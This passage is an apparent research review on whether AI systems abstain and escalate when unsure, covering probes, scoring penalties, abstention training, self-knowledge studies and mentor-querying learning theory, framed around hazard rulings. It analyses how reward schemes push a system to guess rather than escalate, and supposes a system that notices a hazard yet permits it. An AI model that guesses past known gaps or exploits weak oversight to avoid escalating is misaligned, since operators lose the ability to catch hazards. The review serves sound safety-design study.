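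To find out whether the models had detected that a problem was unanswerable, Liu and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems. By the end of the reasoning, the probe could tell the two kinds apart with more than 80% accuracy for most of the models. The researchers also interrupted the reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases that would otherwise have run out of space, the model could correctly answer "I don't know".

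The probe was trained and tested on the same kind of altered problem, so it may partly detect how people altered them. Whether its signal amounts to self-knowledge, a model's ability to tell when its own answer is likely to be wrong, is a separate question. Liu and colleagues still found a use for the signal. When the probe indicated an unanswerable problem during reasoning, they inserted a reminder not to guess and encouraged the model to finish. Correct abstention rose to between 61% and 78%, while accuracy on answerable problems changed by less than 3 percentage points. But encouraging Qwen3-8B to finish early without the reminder nearly doubled its share of invented answers, from 17% to 30%.

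### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess partly because of how developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average and abstaining scores 0, so guessing is better unless p is 0. Of ten popular tests Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave only partial credit.

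They propose subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence that the tester wants a model to have before it answers. The average score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The average score for answering is positive only when p, the probability of being right, is greater than t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points and the average score is 10p − 9. A model that is 80% likely to be right would lose 1 point on average by answering, and one that is 95% likely to be right would gain half a point. Kalai and colleagues want existing tests to state t in their instructions so that a model can adjust to it.

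The penalty for wrong answers can reverse the ranking of two models. EarthRecord has 41 recognition questions that require a map, with three runs each, for a total of 123 runs per model. The published percentages imply that GPT-6 Astra was right in 50 runs, wrong in 1 and abstained in 72, while GPT-6 Sol was right in 88, wrong in 25 and abstained in 10.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Confidence needed | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol |
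|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 50 | 88 |
| 1 | 50% | 49 | 63 |
| 9 | 90% | 41 | −137 |

A developer who counts only right answers would choose Sol, and one who needs 90% confidence would choose Astra. The models weren't told about these penalties, and Sol might have answered less often if it had been.

The same argument applies to a system that gets 1 point for each research project it finishes and 0 for each one it escalates. Without a penalty for hazardous projects, it maximizes its score by never escalating. To make it allow only methods with less than a 0.1% chance of being hazardous, the operator can set t = 0.999, which means a penalty of 999 points. This gives the same threshold as the earlier calculation, where missing a hazard was 1,000 times as bad as a review.

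However, an exam marker knows every right answer, while an operator may never learn that a project was hazardous. If the operator discovers only one hazardous project in ten and the rest still earn a point, the average reward for allowing a method with hazard probability p is

(1 − p) + 0.9p − 0.1p × 999 = 1 − 100p

The system now scores highest by allowing any method with a hazard probability below 1%, ten times the intended limit. The operator could raise the penalty to 9,999 or stop treating an escalated project as a failure. Suppose a perfect reviewer lets harmless projects continue, and these earn 0.95 points after the delay. Escalating then earns 0.95(1 − p) on average, where p is the hazard probability, and even with the original penalty of 999 the system should allow a method only if p is below about 0.05%. Much of the incentive to guess comes from the credit lost by escalating, which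 is easier to fix than the rate of discovery.

### Training models to hold back

Tsvilodub and colleagues changed the reward directly. They first gave 24 questions to people recruited online and analysed answers from 83 of them. People recognised unanswerable questions more often than the reasoning models did, and spent about as long on them as on answerable ones. The models tended to write more for unanswerable questions, although they needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify the missing information.

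The new reward therefore penalises reasoning that continues past that point:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

Accuracy is 1 for a right answer or a correct abstention and 0 otherwise. The reasoning has n sentences, and k is the position of the first one that mentions missing information. If a model first mentions missing information in sentence 10 of 40 and then abstains, its reward is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.375 = 0.625. If it stops after sentence 12 instead, its reward is about 0.92. A model could also raise its reward by mentioning the missing information later, but in practice the training mainly shortened the reasoning.

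This training raised abstention on unanswerable questions by an average of 15 or 18 percentage points (the paper gives both figures) across four models with about 4 billion to 8 billion parameters. Reasoning became 44% shorter, and accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points. A simple length penalty lowered accuracy by 9 points. Rewarding accuracy alone also improved abstention and lowered accuracy by only 2 points, so the gain in abstention doesn't come only from efficiency. Giving credit for correct abstentions helps by itself, as Kalai and colleagues' argument predicts.

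Li and Gu (2026) needed only one training question in *AbstentionOPSD*. It asks for the cost of a 36-minute payphone call and gives the rate after the sixteenth minute, but not the rate before it. They made a frozen copy of the model and told the copy to answer if the question was answerable and abstain if it wasn't. The original model then attempted the question without that instruction, and training moved its word choices towards the copy's. At each word, the training minimised

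Σ q(w) × log[q(w)/r(w)]

where q(w) is the original's probability for word w and r(w) is the copy's. If the original is 90% likely to continue with an assumed rate and 10% likely to stop, while the copy has probabilities of 30% and 70%, the difference is about 0.79. It would be 0 if they agreed. Training thus has most effect where the original guesses and the copy would stop.

After ten updates, Li and Gu tested Qwen3-4B, a small open reasoning model, on 744 new questions, 404 of them unanswerable.

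| Version | Right on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Abstained on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.6% | 47.0% | 0.0% |
| Original with the instruction | 90.3% | 74.8% | 0.6% |
| Trained on 1,120 questions | 90.0% | 76.7% | 0.9% |
| Trained on the payphone question | 87.1% | 86.1% | 3.2% |

Training on the same question with the missing rate restored produced no improvement, which suggests that the improvement came from the rate being missing. The original model identified the missing information in its reasoning for nearly four in five unanswerable questions, but answered 42.7% of those anyway. Training on the question with the rate missing reduced this to 4.5%. A probe of the model's internal activity separated answerable from unanswerable questions equally well before and after this training, which therefore seems to have changed how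 the model responded to missing information rather than its ability to notice it.

The increase in false alarms would matter more outside the test, where unanswerable questions are rarer. If 100 of 10,000 questions were unanswerable, the trained model would abstain correctly on about 86 of them and unnecessarily on about 317 of the other 9,900. Li and Gu also found that further training increased false alarms on hard science questions, where a model's ignorance can resemble a missing fact.

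### How hazard rulings differ

The incentive argument also applies to hazard rulings because it depends only on what the system gains or loses from each decision. Systems that rule on hazards will probably also fail at times to act on problems they notice. For example, a research system could mention in its reasoning that nobody knows where the plastic-digesting gene would spread, then permit the scheme because it was instructed to give a ruling.

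A model will probably find it harder to notice the problem in the bacterial scheme than in the payphone question, though. The payphone question lacks a number that any careful reader would look for. The bacterial scheme could include every gene, dose and growth condition and still fit none of the hazard categories, so a model that has learned to look for missing facts might find none and conclude that it can rule. The test makers also knew which questions were unanswerable, often because they had deleted the necessary facts, but nobody can prepare an answer key for hazards that nobody has thought of.

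Abstaining is also different from refusing a dangerous request. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) tests the two separately because abstention comes from uncertainty and refusal from a policy. Li and Gu found that the changes their training made to the model were almost unrelated to those that would make it refuse harmful requests. Developers may therefore be able to improve abstention without disturbing a model's safety training, but a model that abstains well on mathematics may not hold back on questions about hazards.

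A model counted as abstaining may still answer the question. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes full abstention from responses that express doubt but attempt an answer anyway. AbstentionBench can count both as successes. In a hazard ruling, a response of the second kind, such as "the effects are uncertain, but the method appears to be permitted", would let the experiment go ahead.

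A multiple-choice question without a correct option is the closest match to a method that fits no category. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight recent models questions about Arctic science, then replaced the right option with a wrong one. When the right option was available, the models abstained on 0% to 63% of questions, depending on the model. Removing it raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically clear for just two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra.

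Astra's abstention rate rose the most, from 63% to about 74%. If one question in ten lacked a correct option, an abstention from Astra would raise the probability of a missing option only from 10% to about 12%. Adding "none of these" to a list of hazard categories would therefore do little to reveal new kinds of hazard if the system chose it as indiscriminately as Astra abstained. The questions were specialised, so Astra may have abstained on many because it didn't know the answer, and a reviewer would need to know whether an abstention had that cause or meant that no option was correct.

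## Whether language models know when they are likely to be wrong

Abstaining helps a reviewer only if the model does it mostly on questions it would otherwise get wrong. To do that, the model needs self-knowledge, which psychologists call metacognition when they study it in people.

A language model can be well calibrated without knowing which of its answers are likely to be wrong. A system that gets 80 of 100 hazard rulings right and states 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but a reviewer can't tell from its confidence which 20 rulings to check. To show that, the system has to rank its rulings by giving the wrong ones lower confidence than the right ones. Researchers often measure this ranking with AUROC, which here compares the confidence of right and wrong answers instead of the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images. A system that stated 99% confidence on every right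 ruling and 98% on every wrong one would have a perfect AUROC of 1, despite being badly calibrated.

A system can also rank its rulings well by confidence without knowing anything about itself, by being less confident about long or obscure questions. Anyone who read the questions could do the same. Privileged knowledge is information about a system's own abilities that an outside observer can't get from the question. Two systems with privileged knowledge would be less confident in different rulings, because each would be less confident in the ones it was itself likely to get wrong.

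### Early tests at Anthropic

Much of this research builds on work at the AI company Anthropic. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested models, most of them trained only to predict text, with up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the larger models were better calibrated. Models also wrote their own answers and then judged whether each was true. The answers the largest model rated as probably true were right far more often than its answers overall.

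Kadavath and colleagues tested whether a model could predict how likely it was to answer a question correctly before answering it. They had the model attempt each of a large set of trivia questions 30 times, then trained it to predict the share of correct attempts. The table gives the AUROC of these predictions for the largest model, trained either on trivia alone or on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and Python programming.

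| Test questions | Trained on trivia | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python programming | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The word problems were new to the model in both cases. On new tasks, the model kept some ability to rank its answers by how likely they were to be right, but its calibration mostly did not carry over. After training on trivia, it was generally underconfident on other tasks, and after the wider training it was overconfident on the word problems. A system like this could sort its rulings from most to least doubtful, but an operator couldn't safely compare its stated probabilities with a threshold such as 0.001.

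A model that predicts whether it will answer correctly might only have learned how hard a question is for anyone. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability that were trained on different text. Each predicted its own success somewhat better than the other's, which is weak evidence that models know something about their own abilities beyond how hard a question is in general.

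### Twenty models with a similar sense of difficulty

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) returned to that question with 20 newer models, ranging from Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used 421 to 1,000 questions from each of six benchmarks. The models tried to answer the questions and, separately, judged whether they could, yes or no. On five benchmarks, when a model had answered a question correctly with extra information, they also asked whether it could have done so without that information.

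Yes-or-no judgements are hard to compare across models because some models answer yes more readily than others. Suppose one model answers yes to the 30 easiest of 100 questions and another answers yes to the 70 easiest. They disagree on 40 questions, and the ordinary correlation between their judgements is only 0.43, even though both follow the same order of difficulty. Moran and Whiting therefore used the tetrachoric correlation, which treats each judgement as a hidden continuous score that falls above or below the model's own threshold. In this example the tetrachoric correlation is 1, because the second model is the one that answers yes in every disagreement.

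Moran and Whiting then looked for a small number of underlying scales that could explain the correlations between all 20 models. On general-knowledge questions, a single scale explained about 55% of the variation. The models largely agreed on which questions were hard, and differed mainly in how hard a question had to be before they answered no. The pattern was weaker for academic subjects and law. Mathematics and programming didn't fit a single scale, and Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory because the data violated the method's assumptions.

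A shared sense of difficulty is still useful if it is accurate. To test its accuracy, Moran and Whiting calculated the correlation between each question's position on the main confidence scale and its position on a similar scale for actual performance. They then repeated the calculation without the questions on which nearly all the models agreed, keeping only those that 10% to 90% of the models got right and 10% to 90% said they could answer.

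| Benchmark | All questions | Contested questions only |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Academic subjects | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Law | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| Competition mathematics | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Olympiad mathematics | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Scientific programming | 0.28 | 0.15 |

Much of the models' success at judging difficulty therefore came from questions that were easy for all of them or impossible for all of them. Moran and Whiting say that the relationship "collapses" on contested questions, which is a little too strong. Removing extreme cases tends to shrink any correlation, and some correlation remained for general knowledge and academic subjects. It barely fell, from 0.36 to 0.34, when models looked back at competition problems they had solved with extra information.

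These correlations describe the models as a group. To look for self-knowledge specific to one model, Moran and Whiting compared every pair of models on the questions where one answered yes and the other no. If models' answers reflect their own abilities, the one that answered yes should do better. They measured this with Kendall's tau, a correlation that is 1 if differences in confidence always match differences in performance and 0 if they are unrelated. The average tau was 0.037 for general knowledge, 0.025 for Olympiad mathematics and 0.072 for competition mathematics.

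Even a high tau wouldn't prove that a model has privileged knowledge. Suppose a strong model can answer the easiest eight of ten questions, a weak one can answer the easiest four, and each correctly says which ones it can answer. They differ only on the fifth to eighth questions, where the strong model says yes and answers correctly, while the weak one says no and answers incorrectly. Tau is therefore 1, but each model could achieve this using only the difficulty of the questions and its own overall ability. When Moran and Whiting restricted the test to pairs of models with similar accuracy, the correlation disappeared on every benchmark except competition mathematics. On the other benchmarks, a model's judgement of what it could answer matched another model's performance about as well as its own.

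The exception came mainly from pairs that combined a reasoning model with an ordinary one, which had a median tau of 0.129. Pairs in which both models were of the same type showed no significant effect. Moran and Whiting found that the reasoning models, when asked only whether they could solve a problem, often solved it and then reported how the attempt had gone. They count this as doing the task rather than as self-knowledge.

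An operator need not be so strict, because it is useful to find out that a system gets stuck when it tries a problem. This is less helpful for hazard rulings. A failed attempt at a mathematics problem often shows signs of failure, such as a contradiction in the working, but an attempt at a hazard ruling usually produces a ruling with no such sign that it is wrong.

A single yes or no also doesn't show how doubtful a model is. Moran and Whiting therefore chose a typical model for each benchmark, and two for general knowledge, and asked each one 20 times about every question. The share of yes answers predicted success with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.73, so the weak results don't come only from the yes-or-no format.

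### Training models to report what they know

Training can improve these reports considerably. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked models trivia questions and, in separate conversations, whether they knew the answers. Their main measure is

d′ = Φ⁻¹(R) − Φ⁻¹(W)

where R is the share of right answers for which the model said it knew, W is the share of wrong answers for which it said so, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A d′ of 0 means that the reports carry no information, and a d′ of 1 is moderate. For example, Gemini 3 Flash said it knew for 97% of the questions it got right and 88% of those it got wrong, so its d′ is 1.88 − 1.20 = 0.68. The values of R and W below follow from the percentages that Park and colleagues published.

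| Model | Accuracy | Said it knew, when right (R) | Said it knew, when wrong (W) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 84% | 53% | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36% | 23% | 15% | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 3B after training | 51% | 71% | 31% | 1.02 |

Gemini's reports of whether it knew the answer matched its results on 91% of questions, the highest rate among the three company models, but it could have reached 93% by always saying that it knew.

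The training method makes many copies of a model with small random changes, scores them, and moves the original towards the copies with the highest scores. A copy earns one point for a right answer and one for correctly reporting whether it knew. Park and colleagues at first rewarded only the report, and the model learned to answer "I don't know" to every question, which made its reports of ignorance accurate but left it useless for answering questions.

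Although the training used only English trivia, the improvement carried over to other material. On three other sets of questions, the 3-billion-parameter model's d′ rose from 0.27 to 1.17, from 0.34 to 0.84 and from 0.19 to 0.60. A smaller model improved by 0.14 to 0.21 in Chinese, Korean and Spanish. Park and colleagues also taught the smaller model a set of invented facts, so that it couldn't judge its knowledge by how familiar a topic sounded. The trivia training raised its d′ on questions about these facts from 0.20 to 0.65. This is some of the best evidence that a model can learn to consult its own memory, although some invented facts may have been easier to memorise than others.

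The same experiments show that a large improvement in calibration can bring little improvement in ranking. A method designed to improve calibration cut the 3-billion-parameter model's expected calibration error from 73% to 2%, but raised its AUROC only from 0.60 to 0.64. Training for self-knowledge raised AUROC to 0.75. A method that teaches models to refuse questions beyond their knowledge did well on its own measure but lowered d′ from 0.44 to −0.24 in a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

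### What the trained models had learned

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, investigated what such training teaches. They gave ten small open models multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic, and trained each to predict, before answering, the probability it would assign to the correct option. They tested the models on topics left out of the training. Before training, the correlation between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.04, and afterwards it was 0.73. (The comparison isn't exact, because the models stated a number before training, while afterwards a probe read the prediction from their internal activity.)

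The trained models were partly predicting something other than accuracy. Yax and colleagues define a model's consistency on a question as

1 + (Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log M

where M is the number of options and pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to option i. Consistency is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it puts everything on one option. Suppose a model gives one of four options 97% and the others 1% each. Its consistency is 0.88, whether or not that option is correct. If it is wrong, the model's accuracy on the question is only 0.01.

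The models' confidence followed their accuracy on questions similar to the training data, but followed their consistency more closely on less similar questions. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On unfamiliar medical topics, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. Qwen was therefore highly confident about many medical questions on which it reliably chose the same wrong answer.

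Yax and colleagues suggest that a model can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, and that both can produce the same internal signal. If so, such errors may be undetectable from the inside. The models in this experiment were small and answered without reasoning, so a larger model that worked through the question might notice some of these errors. The result is still a reason for caution in hazard rulings, because confidence in unfamiliar cases is the most likely to reflect consistency alone.

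### Noticing a change in internal activity

Other experiments test whether a model can observe its own internal state. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this on Claude models at Anthropic. To represent a concept such as "dust", Lindsey recorded a model's internal activity on a prompt about dust and subtracted the average activity for other words. Lindsey then added the difference to the model's activity during a new conversation, after explaining in the prompt that a researcher might inject a "thought" in this way, and asked the model whether it had noticed one.

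A trial counted as a success only if the model named the injected concept and reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't infer the injection from its own text. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials, and it reported no injections in 100 trials without one. The injections didn't make it say yes more often to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to say yes doesn't explain its reports.

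Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that a model could pass this test by noticing that something was unusual, without monitoring its internal state. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but did not change its internal activity. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had both detected some real injections, often reported injections in these trials too. When the models could also choose "the prompt was manipulated" as an answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues couldn't run the test on Lindsey's Claude models, so the result may not apply to those models.

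A general sense that something is unusual could still be a reason to escalate, but, as with the drug impurities, unfamiliarity may be only a weak sign of danger.

*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning the rules by which they choose a response, although this ability doesn't carry over easily between models or tasks. But a model that can predict its answer may not know whether that answer is right. For example, a system might correctly predict that it will permit the plastic-digesting bacteria without knowing that it shouldn't.

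### Whether more capable models know themselves better

Calibration has generally improved with capability, but ranking has improved less consistently. Before special training, the d′ of the Qwen2.5 models that Park and colleagues tested rose from 0.20 to 0.29 to 0.64 as their size rose from 1.5 to 3 to 7 billion parameters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT 5.2 did better still. However, Gemini 3 Flash answered more questions correctly than GPT 5.2 but was worse at identifying which ones it could answer. The small model trained for self-knowledge narrowly beat all three at this, so targeted training can matter more than size.

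*Metacognition in LLMs*, a July 2026 survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues, reports a consistent association between model size and metacognitive ability, but most of the evidence comes from models with fewer than 9 billion parameters or from company models of undisclosed size. Training for reasoning doesn't reliably improve this ability. In one study the survey describes, long reasoning improved performance on a task but made models worse at judging their own success. In another, reasoning models predicted their success no better than ordinary models did.

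The survey reports the clearest progress in how models explain their decisions. GPT-5 could describe about as well as people can how much weight it had given to different factors in a decision, while GPT-4o could not. This would help a reviewer understand why a system had permitted a method. But a system could accurately report that it permitted the bacteria because they are non-pathogenic, and still have overlooked where the gene might spread.

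Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the two most capable models that Lindsey tested, detected injected concepts best, though capability made little difference among the others. Moran and Whiting found no private self-knowledge in a comparison that included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The newer GPT-6 and Claude Fable models that have since done well on some tests of abstention may also have better self-knowledge.

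### Whether the warning has to be private

For escalation, it may not matter whether a model knows anything about its own likely errors that another model couldn't learn. A system that escalates its doubtful rulings needs a signal that tracks error, and that signal is just as useful if another model could have produced it.

Moran and Whiting's own data support this objection. They compared three ways to predict whether a typical model would get a question right. The first was the model's own judgement, averaged over 20 attempts, and the second was the share of all the models that said they could answer. The third was a simple program, fitted to known results, that measured features of the question and of the model's reasoning about its confidence, such as length and the use of words like "maybe", "wait" and "stuck".

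The group's judgement beat the model's own in six of seven comparisons and practically tied in the other. For Claude 3 Haiku on general knowledge, for example, the group's AUROC was 0.75 and Haiku's own was 0.62. The program beat the model's own judgement in four of the seven. On law questions, the program's AUROC was 0.79, while the model's own was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. An operator could therefore get a better warning by polling several models or analysing a model's reasoning than by asking the model how sure it is.

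Even an imperfect signal can catch many errors if the system acts on it readily. Suppose a system makes 1,000 rulings, 100 of them wrong, and escalates whenever it outputs "I don't know". At the rates Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed on trivia, it would escalate about 47 wrong rulings and 141 right ones. A perfect reviewer would correct those 47, leaving 53 errors. At GPT 5.2's rates, it would escalate 23 wrong rulings and 42 right ones, leaving 77 errors. The two models have almost the same d′, so most of the difference comes from how readily they output "I don't know", which an operator may be able to change by adjusting a threshold.

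Private knowledge does matter if the reviewer is another AI model, because escalation helps only if the reviewer is more likely to be right. If the same cases are hard for both models, the system's doubt is also a reason to doubt the reviewer. The operator needs to know how the two models differ on that particular case to choose the better judge, which is the information Moran and Whiting failed to find. A human specialist or a laboratory test is more likely than a second model to go wrong on different cases from the system.

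### When the categories themselves are wrong

Researchers studying a model's confidence need an answer key to tell which of its answers were right. If a system's hazard categories are incomplete, its answer key may be incomplete in the same way. Suppose an operator trains a system to predict which of its rulings reviewers will uphold, and the reviewers work from the same list of poisons, explosives and known pathogens as the system. They would uphold a ruling that permitted the plastic-digesting bacteria, and the training would make the system more confident about similar rulings.

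The other warning signs could fail too. The system might permit the scheme every time the operator asked, without expressing any doubt in its reasoning, and other models that had learned the same categories might give the same ruling.

Giving the system an extra category for everything else has not worked well. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced one option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell. Even the largest model chose the new option too rarely, and showing it 20 examples didn't help. On the Arctic science test, however, some newer models often abstained when a correct option was available.

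Judging one option at a time worked better in 2022, when Kadavath and colleagues showed the largest model a single proposed answer and asked whether it was true. The model was well calibrated, except that it was overconfident when nearly certain. An operator could use a similar method for hazard rulings, asking separately whether a new method fits each category and escalating it if the answer is always no. The categories would need to include kinds of method known to be safe, because a harmless method and a new type of hazard would both fail to match any known danger. This approach would send many harmless new methods to reviewers, and it would still let the bacteria through if the system was confident that they were an ordinary example of environmental clean-up.

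## Learning agents that ask a mentor before acting

None of the warning signs described so far is guaranteed to work on a new kind of hazard. Learning theorists have worked out what such a guarantee would require. In their models, an agent (a program that chooses a series of actions) can consult a mentor before it acts. The mentor may be a person or a program that people already trust.

### Answering only when certain

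*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a learner that may decline to answer but must not be wrong. Inputs arrive one at a time, in the least helpful order possible, and the learner either answers each one or says "I don't know". A single answer that is off by more than a set margin fails the whole run, and the probability of failure must stay below a set limit. The learner sees the right answer after each "I don't know", but it can say "I don't know" only a limited number of times.

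In one of their examples, a bar has one customer, the instigator, who starts a fight whenever he or she is there, unless another customer, the peacemaker, is there too. The learner has to predict fights without knowing who is who. With three customers, Ann, Bob and Cal, there are six possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, which the table lists with the instigator first. An instigator who is alone fights the staff.

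| In the bar | Pairs that predict a fight | Learner's answer | What happens | Pairs left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Bob | Ann–Cal, Bob–Cal | I don't know | Fight | Ann–Cal, Bob–Cal |
| Ann and Cal | None | No fight | No fight | Ann–Cal, Bob–Cal |
| Ann | Ann–Cal | I don't know | Fight | Ann–Cal |

The learner answers only when all the remaining pairs agree. It can say "I don't know" at most five times, because each time eliminates at least one pair. On the second night, the learner predicts correctly without knowing who the instigator is, because both remaining pairs give the same answer.

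This works only if the true explanation is among those the learner started with. Suppose there is no instigator, and Ann and Bob fight whenever they are both in the bar. The first night still leaves Ann–Cal and Bob–Cal. When Ann then comes alone and nothing happens, only Bob–Cal is left. The learner is now wrongly certain that all three can drink together in peace. A system whose explanations of harm include only poisons, explosives and pathogens could make the same mistake about the plastic-digesting bacteria.

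A learner may also need to ask an enormous number of questions to be certain. Suppose that methods differ in 20 yes-or-no features and exactly one combination is hazardous. A learner that always guesses "harmless" makes only one mistake, while a learner that must never be wrong may have to see 2²⁰ − 1 combinations (about a million) before it is sure. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) calls the demand for absolute certainty "excessively strong" for this reason. But the guessing learner's one mistake is to call the hazardous combination harmless, so an operator can't simply drop the demand.

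### Why the chances multiply

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) relaxes the demand by letting the agent make mistakes as long as they add almost nothing to the risk of catastrophe, defined as any irreparable harm. At each of T steps, the agent receives an input and either chooses an action or queries the mentor, who shows what they would do with that input. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in real life people learn whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was.

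The agent's objective is the product of the payoffs, which is its chance of getting through the whole run. An agent with a 0.999 chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has an average payoff that looks nearly perfect. Over 1,000 steps, however, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

To have a 99% chance over the same run, it would need about 0.99999 at each step.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell judge the agent by its regret, the mentor's probability of getting through the run without a fatal mistake minus the agent's. If those probabilities are 0.99 and 0.37, the regret is 0.62. Most learning theory requires only that the average regret per step shrink towards zero, which would allow 1,000 fatal mistakes in a million steps. Here, the total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor must both approach zero as runs get longer. The agent knows the length of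 the run in advance and sets its level of caution accordingly.

### When asking now and then is not enough

The model assumes that advice carries over between similar inputs, which Plaut, Zhu and Russell call local generalization. If the agent faces input x and copies what the mentor did for another input x′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from what the mentor's own choice for x would give by at most

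L × (distance between x and x′)

where L is a fixed number. With L = 0.1 and a distance of 0.02, borrowed advice costs at most 0.002.

Even with this assumption, the general result is negative. For any agent that asks on a vanishing share of steps, there is a situation in which its regret approaches 1, the worst possible value. In that situation, the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

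The proof divides the inputs into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other slightly risky, and advice about one section doesn't help with the others. Suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 queries, with L = 1 and inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1. At least 9,000 sections never get a query, so the agent has to guess on about 900,000 steps and is wrong on about half of them. Each wrong guess adds only 0.000025 to the risk on average, but after 450,000 of them the agent's chance of having avoided catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

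The positive result also requires that the mentor's behaviour follow a rule from a known class of limited complexity. "Permit any dose below some cutoff" is such a rule. If the mentor permits 0.3 and refuses 0.6, the agent knows what the mentor would do for every dose except those between 0.3 and 0.6. In the impossible case, the mentor's rule has a separate, unrelated answer for every section, and the number of sections grows with the length of the run.

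Plaut, Zhu and Russell give an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking both approach zero if the class has a finite VC dimension and the inputs aren't too concentrated in any small region. VC dimension is the measure of complexity that also appeared in the theory of image detectors. If an adversary can choose the inputs exactly, the proof requires a stricter condition, a finite Littlestone dimension. The cutoff rule doesn't meet this condition, because an adversary can keep choosing doses in the gap.

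A stream of discoveries that each do harm in a different way would look more like the impossible case. For example, a ruling on a new crystal form of table salt doesn't help the agent judge whether gene-swapping bacteria are hazardous.

### How the algorithm decides to ask

The algorithm keeps a collection of rules that the mentor might be following. It gives less weight to rules that have disagreed with the mentor's answers, and uses the weighted rules to propose an action. It also occasionally queries the mentor at random, even on familiar inputs, to keep the weights up to date.

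Before acting on a proposal, the algorithm searches the unfamiliar cases it has already asked about for the most similar one where the mentor took *the same action*. If that case is farther away than a set limit, the algorithm asks again. Suppose the limit is 0.05, and the mentor has permitted an input at 0.30 and refused one at 0.60. A new input arrives at 0.58. If the proposal is to refuse, the algorithm refuses without asking, because the mentor refused an input only 0.02 away. If the proposal is to permit, the algorithm asks, because the nearest permitted input is 0.28 away.

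The weighting limits how often the agent differs from the mentor, and the distance check limits how much risk each difference can add. For example, if 200 wrong actions each add at most 0.00001 to the risk, together they add at most 0.002.

An operator could use the same check for hazard rulings by requiring the system to consult a reviewer before permitting a method, unless a reviewer has already permitted a very similar one. This is stricter than escalating only unfamiliar methods, because the system must also consult a reviewer before permitting a familiar method that closely resembles a prohibited one.

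### Earning a reward and working without a mentor

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may achieve nothing else. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to agents that must also earn a reward in a world where some actions can't be undone. The paper illustrates the difficulty with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and an agent that has tried neither can't tell which is which.

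Some earlier definitions of success judged an agent only from where it had ended up, so an agent in Hell counted as successful because nothing it did there could make a difference. The 2025 paper runs the mentor and the agent separately from the same starting point and compares their total rewards, so a wrong first choice counts against the agent for the rest of the run. Under assumptions like those of the earlier model, the agent's average reward approaches or exceeds the mentor's, and its rate of asking approaches zero.

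That rate can fall very slowly. The bound on the number of queries grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe an input. The table shows the share of steps on which this bound allows a query, ignoring constant factors.

| Dimensions | Run of a million steps | Run of a billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 32% | 18% |
| 20 | 72% | 61% |
| 100 | 93% | 90% |

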